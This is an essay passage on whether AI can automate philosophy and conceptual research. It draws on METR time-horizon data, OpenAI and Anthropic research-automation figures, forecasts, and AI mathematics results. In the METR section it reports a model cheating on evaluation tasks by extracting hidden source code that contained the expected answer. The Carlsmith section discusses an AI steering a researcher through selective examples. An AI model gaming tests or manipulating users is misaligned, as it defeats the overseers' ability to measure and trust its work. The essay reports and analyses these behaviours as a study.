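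In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the problem. He described the views of four people he knew. One expected the first developers of advanced AI to quickly copy human minds into computers and leave the philosophy to the copies. Another had an unpublished solution but was too busy to discuss it. A third occasionally thought about the problem, and the fourth considered it important but was better suited to other work. Dai reasonably took their answers as a sign that nobody had the problem under control, though they are weak evidence of how hard it is.

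One commenter on that post disagreed with Dai, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and stay sensible only through regular contact with reality. He expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified in this way. If the commenter is right, automated philosophy still looks risky, because a system that does a century of abstract reasoning in a week without contact with reality could go far astray.

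The same commenter suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Another reader concluded that if there is no right method for AI to discover, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate the work.

### Whether science and philosophy need the same skills

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of his field and what it would imply for AI. Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it progresses through small contributions from thousands of people rather than rare leaps by visionaries. On this view, AI that can do the natural and formal sciences should also be able to do philosophy, and many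 copies could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

The post contrasts this with a 2023 remark by Dai, who doubted that one set of AI methods would suit both subjects, given how much better people understand science. Its writer had earlier leaned towards Williamson but now thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though not confidently.

A commenter on the post asked why, if philosophy is just another science, nobody has produced even a rough formal account of it. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for weighting every hypothesis a computer could represent, starting with more weight on simpler ones and updating on the evidence. Neither account is complete, but philosophy has nothing similar. Another commenter replied that philosophy is a kind of thinking, which nobody has formalised either. That may be right, but it gives no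 reason to expect philosophy to be easy to automate.

Williamson's view is a good reason to expect AI to become capable of philosophy, since spotting a bad inference takes much the same skill in philosophy as in science. It is a much weaker reason to expect that people will be able to tell when AI has done philosophy well. An AI that rejected quantum mechanics would soon design electronics that didn't work, but an AI with a mistaken view of what is good might never encounter anything that revealed the mistake. Arguing that automated philosophy will be reliable because automated science is reliable assumes that scientists' skills, rather than the results that correct them, make science reliable.

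Williamson recommends that philosophers prefer precision to profundity and, where they can, build formal models that make testable predictions, according to the summary of a lecture on his methods, *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025). The lecturer considers this one fruitful way of doing philosophy. Answers to questions treated this way would be easier to check, so people could hand those questions to AI more safely. For example, a model of how to divide resources could predict which divisions a rule allows and show that the rule gives everything to whoever makes the most copies of herself, though people would still have to judge whether that result was unfair.

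### How much philosophy safe AI needs

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) is about the part of philosophy that extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Someone may know what honesty requires between friends but not what it requires of a system that talks to a million people at once. There may be no objectively correct answer, but people may still care that AI extends the concept in a way they would endorse. Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning "human-like" because it may depend on facts about people that would not be true of other intelligent beings. He questions how much of this philosophy AI has to get right, and how soon.

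He thinks an advanced AI will probably understand how people would extend their concepts, and that the main difficulty is getting it to reason that way itself. But he does not think people must solve ethics, or even find a reliable procedure for solving it, before they can build AI safely. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong. An AI that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask people. People also make philosophical mistakes all the time, some of them serious, without ruining the future. The strangest cases often matter least. If nobody can say whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, it may also have less of whatever makes life valuable.

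Carlsmith would therefore first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, and use it for research, including much conceptual research. Those systems could then help people with questions that need a subtler grasp of human values, such as policy on settling space. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must finish the philosophy first, but Dai's worry about speed remains. Asking people works only if they have time to think and know enough to answer well. If an AI has to make a hundred important decisions a day, people would soon be unable to keep up, and the AI may not recognise every decision that raises a philosophical question. Carlsmith's plan depends partly on change being slow enough to consult people.

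He also concedes that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than any other kind of conceptual research. People can't yet check a forecast about 2040 or safely test the claim that a powerful AI won't kill everyone, but they can grade the forecaster on shorter-term questions and see how similar safety arguments held up for weaker systems. Ethics has no such substitute, because people can find out how opinion has changed and where philosophers now agree, but not whether the agreement is correct.

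Carlsmith thinks that what counts as manipulation may be the philosophical question people are least able to postpone. Almost any advanced AI that helps with research will be able to influence the people it works with. Suppose one gives a researcher three definitions of a claimant, describes each accurately, and chooses examples that make her prefer the third. It might be teaching her or manipulating her, and the difference may depend on details she can't see. She could ask a second AI system whether the first had manipulated her, but that system would also need a sound concept of manipulation, and she would have to judge its answer using beliefs the first system had already influenced.

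## How much research AI does today, and how fast the share grows

How soon people will have to rely on AI for conceptual research depends partly on how much research it can already do. Nobody has measured AI's share of the world's research labour, so the best evidence comes from tests of AI agents on software tasks and from the records of companies that use such agents to develop new models.

### How METR measures time horizons

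METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. For most tasks it pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to try, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The method, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, amounts to

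P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon.

If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. An agent with a horizon of two working days may therefore still fail fairly often on half-hour tasks.

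| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

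*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are nearer four months. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is almost six years at seven months each and about two and a half years at 89 days.

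The trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR's analysis leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, a possibility that remains untested.

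An hour on METR's scale may also represent much less than an hour of a researcher's normal work, because the people METR times are new to each task and someone who knows the project might finish far sooner. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

### Why the original tests ran out

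METR measures a model's horizon, the length of task at which it fails half the time. This requires enough tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5, six months earlier, the low end would mean that the horizon doubles in about a year, and the high end in about six weeks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

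When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered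 none of them useful.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

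By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day its research staff worked. Before June the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. Whether the agents have matched the staff's output depends on how long people would have needed for the same work. If agents work four times as fast as people and half of what they do is useful, 3.1 agent-days replace 6.2 human days. If they work at human speed and a tenth is useful, they replace about a third of a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

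A November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, is more informative because it estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

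Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude models made the ratings, and a task that Claude leads may still need a lot of human help, so the 26 per cent isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. The share can't keep multiplying at that rate for another six months, because it would pass 100 per cent. In June, Anthropic said that reviewing the code Claude writes had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Narayanan expects this kind of bottleneck.

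### Naam's case that real work lags behind the tests

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's tests and a general index of AI ability give task lengths 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's task length rose much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

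Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are slower than experts. Naam says an expert may work up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as the agents improve. A two-hour task in October would then be harder for AI than one in March was, which would hide some of the progress.

The result also depends on which success rate people choose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, with each range of lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, gives the following:

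| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 per cent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80 per cent horizon barely increased. Agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If both trends continued, agents would succeed half the time on a 40-hour task by about July 2028, but wouldn't succeed 80 per cent of the time until late 2037.

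This calculation is rough because two success rates can't determine a curve with any confidence. If agents had completed 30 per cent instead of 35 per cent of the longer tasks in October, the fitted 80 per cent horizon would have been 36 minutes, and its doubling time less than five months. Naam's estimate is better evidence for the shorter tasks, which the table above reaches only by extrapolation. Still, the two dates show how people can reach conclusions nine years apart from the same company's records.

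The success rate that matters depends on how long an answer takes to check. If a program can test the answer in seconds, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of work, because it can try again. A researcher who needs a day to judge an argument about space governance gets much less from the same success rate.

### Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR, which examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October, estimated somewhat faster progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic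 using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that most of this acceleration was due to AI, and that it did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The new figure does not directly contradict the old one, since the interval includes values well below two. METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's blog post on the report.

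METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but gives that number little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations. METR thinks the speed-up on well-defined tasks could be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers work that is easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier years used for comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam suspects that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

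Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up a company. The higher estimates can still be consistent with the lower ones. Under the formula for a project with a slow step, the whole project becomes 1.9 times as fast if 52 per cent of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays at its old pace.

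METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Its report is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI development noticeably, but much weaker evidence that AI does most of the work, since Anthropic's researchers told METR they use the models mainly as assistants.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

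Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the software feedback loop would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and their condition is

r × e × k > 1

As before, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. The term *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and *k* converts efficiency gains into index points.

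Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *k* at 6.5, so a 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.65 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 0.65 points must raise research effort by at least 10 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

By one estimate, each extra point in a model's score has recently added about 9 per cent to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that period Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, an initial 10 per cent gain leads to another of about 6 per cent, then one of 3.4 per cent, and so on, until the total levels off at about 24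 per cent.

This conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which is below the current 9 per cent. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only staff work. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff account for the same share of all research costs, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

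The value of *e* has also been rising. METR's poll figure of 12 was about double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research effort grows by 15 per cent a point, it doubles every five points. So if the polls were accurate and the newer model scored fewer than five points higher, the condition might have been met. Informal polls are too weak to support a conclusion on their own, but they are a reason not to treat the 9 per cent as settled.

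Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach conceptual research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the acceleration to continue, so mathematics and programming could advance very quickly while messier fields progressed slowly. The acceleration could also be short-lived if AI improved only some parts of the process. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can only double in speed.

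### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecasts of automated research differ by decades, partly because forecasters set different standards for what counts. AI Futures, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Zvi does the same in *Quickly, There's No Time* and reviews the forecasts that people revised after METR's report. OpenAI has a target date for an AI researcher that works under supervision, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has forecast AI that needs no supervision. The magazine Exame reported on a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others about the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts and forecasters with strong track records about AI that could do nearly every kind of desk work.

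| Forecaster | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | AI can fully automate AI research | Apparently above 50% for 2027 |
| Zvi | The same | Not far below 50% for 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can do research projects that take months | Mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| Jack Clark | AI can build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
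| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for the other forecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures entry is inferred from Zvi's remark that, unlike the group, he puts the chance below half. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before most of the evidence from inside the companies appeared.

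The early and late dates could both be right. AI might automate its own development in 2028 and still be worse than the best lawyers, diplomats or philosophers for years afterwards. Someone who expects it to learn those jobs soon after needs a further argument that the ability to improve algorithms carries over to them.

Some past forecasts have been too low and others too high. According to Zvi's earlier post, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that. But Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario predicted AI would by now do real tasks more than a hundred times longer than it actually can. People may have expected agents to become more reliable than they did, without realizing how much unreliable agents could help.

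### What these measures leave out

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is about all research, but almost all of this evidence is about software and AI. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI research at the leading companies and that agents do ten times as much work as they do. The agents would then do the work of 100,000 people, or 1 per cent of the world's ten million researchers. AI could therefore do most of the research inside AI companies while doing very little of research as a whole. AI research agents might then spread to other fields quickly, but the companies' figures don't show how quickly.

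METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially in domains such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) said agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

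A few measures come closer to conceptual work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of choices about how to proceed in AI research. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one of the five tasks was Cooper and colleagues' set of philosophical critiques, and the November update also includes a test of scoring philosophical arguments. These tests measure how well AI does a small part of the work, not how much philosophy or strategy it does or how many hours it saves the people who do that work.

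### Evidence that would favour either side

The case that AI will soon do most research would be stronger if the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and Google began to double every few months. People would also need to step in less often on tasks that take a day or more, and agents would need to do more of the planning. Anthropic would need to keep progressing at no less than twice its old pace after catching up with its competitors, without a matching rise in spending. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a newer model could show whether each index point adds more than 15 per cent to their output.

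The slower view would gain support if agents kept setting records on METR's longer tests while their reliability on ordinary tasks hardly improved, or if companies spent more and more on agents without releasing better models any faster. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month. Rising spending could mean agents are doing much more of the research, or that researchers are running many more attempts to get one good result.

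For conceptual research, somebody would first have to collect the data. A group such as Forethought could keep records like OpenAI's, noting which tasks its researchers give to AI, how long each would have taken by hand, how often someone has to step in, and how much of the result ends up in the finished work. The researcher with two free years would learn more about when AI could take over her study of space governance from a year of such records than from another doubling of the horizon for software.

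## How well AI does conceptual work, and whether people can judge it

The best evidence on the quality of AI's work comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. For philosophy, the evidence is a few small tests and many impressions. The hours that AI saves a strategy group don't measure quality, since a treatise on space governance can save just as many hours if it is wrong.

### Problems where a computer checks the answer

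The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test built from 68 of these. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them as significant and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

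OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. It solved two of these five problems in all ten attempts, but the other three in only four out of ten. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Nearly all the money went to failed attempts. Epoch AI could tolerate so many failures because Lean checked the attempts and nobody had to read the failed ones. If an AI system wrote 172 bad arguments about space governance and five good ones, and each took a philosopher a day to judge, the bad ones would take about nine months of working days.

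The test probably understates how well Astra finds proofs, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. But the test has a fixed list of problems and counts every failure, whereas when a company announces a solution, outsiders seldom know how many other problems it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI solutions to open problems fell short of a systematic study.

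The results soon looked out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released, on 372 open problems or groups of problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have solved roughly 9 per cent of them.

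Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with a Lean proof, which is about a third of them and 3 per cent of all the problems attempted. By late November the share had apparently grown to about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had promised to add Lean proofs as it obtained them, which may explain the rise, but the two figures may also count results differently.

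A result without a Lean proof may still be right, but people have to check it by reading it, as they would a philosophical argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

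So few corrections could mean that the papers are mostly sound. thezvi argues that the model must be checking its own work well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more. This is a fair point about the famous results, which attract the most readers, but it is weaker for the rest, because many of the papers run to over 100 pages. If mathematicians had closely read only a tenth of the manuscripts when those 17 needed correcting, and the rest were no better, a full reading would turn up about 170. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but that some of the proofs no computer has checked will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

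Even if many of those proofs fail, the 127 machine-checked solutions are strong evidence that AI can now do original mathematics that experts had tried and failed to do. They don't show how often AI succeeds on problems of a given kind, because OpenAI has not published the list of failures, though Sutherland has asked it to.

### What a checked proof leaves for people to judge

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had actually found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. The mathematics was correct but not new, so the announcement was false. Lean cannot catch this kind of mistake. It also cannot check whether the formal statement a model proved matches the problem people wanted solved, or whether the answer matters.

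A Lean proof may not even support the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. When they asked Astra to write the same argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the written argument was sound.

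They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One step in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how fast it changes, how fast that changes, and so on). The closest step in the Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. In another step, both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

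Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. They show that resolving the ambiguities in such writing is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. The result concerns all possible texts, so people may still be able to translate a particular paper correctly.

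In mathematics, a mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version is often tolerable, because anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version. In philosophy, people usually need the argument itself. If an AI system gave the researcher a sound formal derivation from premises slightly different from those in its essay, she would still have to compare the two sets of premises herself, because a small change in the definition of a claimant could alter who gets a share of space.

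### Skill at the part nobody scores

Some experts found the manuscripts very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era.

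Asking another AI system didn't obviously help much. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the release, and it described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". Either the result is badly wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol raised a false alarm, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured one aspect of style that matters for conceptual work, the reuse of reasoning. A mathematician who needs the same reasoning five times can prove it once, as a lemma, and refer back to it. Aryal compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, which people wrote. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece only once, and how much of that saving its writer had achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent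 of the possible saving and mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. Among proofs that don't call on automatic tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. Removing unnecessary intermediate claims would have shortened 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's.

A good lemma is a little like a good concept because it lets people handle many cases at once. Aryal's figures fit the suspicion that AI is better at getting answers than at finding concepts that simplify a subject. But mathlib is a library, so its contributors have good reason to tidy their proofs for others to use. The model's ideas may also have been more elegant than its Lean code.

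A model that could solve problems experts had failed to solve wrote some papers that experts couldn't follow. This is a small piece of evidence, from a single field, that skill doesn't spread easily from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The unclear writing may also reflect a lack of effort, since OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and says it will improve the writing in future releases.

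It is also unclear how well AI chooses questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the solved problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, had proposed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to do part of the work that Narayanan expects people to keep doing. But thezvi accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, warned in September that companies which treat open problems as tests may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

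People are slow to judge some results, even when they have strong incentives to hurry. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

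### Open-ended research

To predict where this success will spread, Africa looks at five properties that he thinks decide how soon AI can do a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on. Proving a stated theorem in Lean does well on all five. Deciding how to share out distant galaxies does badly on most of them, because there is no easy way to check the answer, the task has no agreed specification, feedback may never come, and the work draws on law, physics, economics and ethics.

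He places open-ended technical work, such as finding a new proof strategy or working out what a pattern inside a model represents, between carrying out a clear plan and turning a vague worry into a precise question. In March 2026 he guessed that AI would take over well-scoped mathematics 6 to 12 months after experimental work on machine learning. OpenAI's release came less than seven months later, so he probably underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. He expected a lag because models scored no better on hard mathematics than on hard programming, and because it is hard to check whether a theorist has left the right things out of a simplified problem. The second reason still applies, since somebody has already simplified the problems on Bloom's list.

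In experimental work, researchers can partly make up for poor intuition by trying many things. Africa gives the example of running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a strong one. But he describes slow progress at Google DeepMind on debate as an oversight method, despite strong teams and access to automation. The researchers ran into obstacles that were hard to foresee, including AI juries whose members made the same mistakes.

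Two studies from the summer of 2026 are consistent with this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were asked to fix.

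The different tasks may explain the different results. Someone who names a failure in advance has already decided most of what a solution must do, but an agent given an open question must also decide what counts as a good answer. Neither study is large enough to establish this. If the agents in the first study had a 50% chance of satisfying the authors on each attempt, they would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. Authors may also be hard to satisfy when a machine approaches their question differently.

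To assess AI's strategic judgement, such as deciding which threats a field should worry about, Africa had to rely mostly on the absence of claims about it. AI companies were reporting that AI did more and more of their engineering, but not that it set their research direction. He suspected that AI would take over this kind of judgement last, and he recommended testing new models on proposing and rating research directions.

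### Decision theory and philosophy

Decision theory is a good test of AI on philosophy because it includes both questions that have agreed answers and questions that don't. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

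Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Under evidential decision theory, the best choice is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can cause matters. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Anyone can check which choice follows from each theory, but philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

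*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes both questions with agreed answers and questions on which philosophers disagree. Among the models tested, those that got more of the agreed answers right also tended to side with evidential decision theory on the disputed questions.

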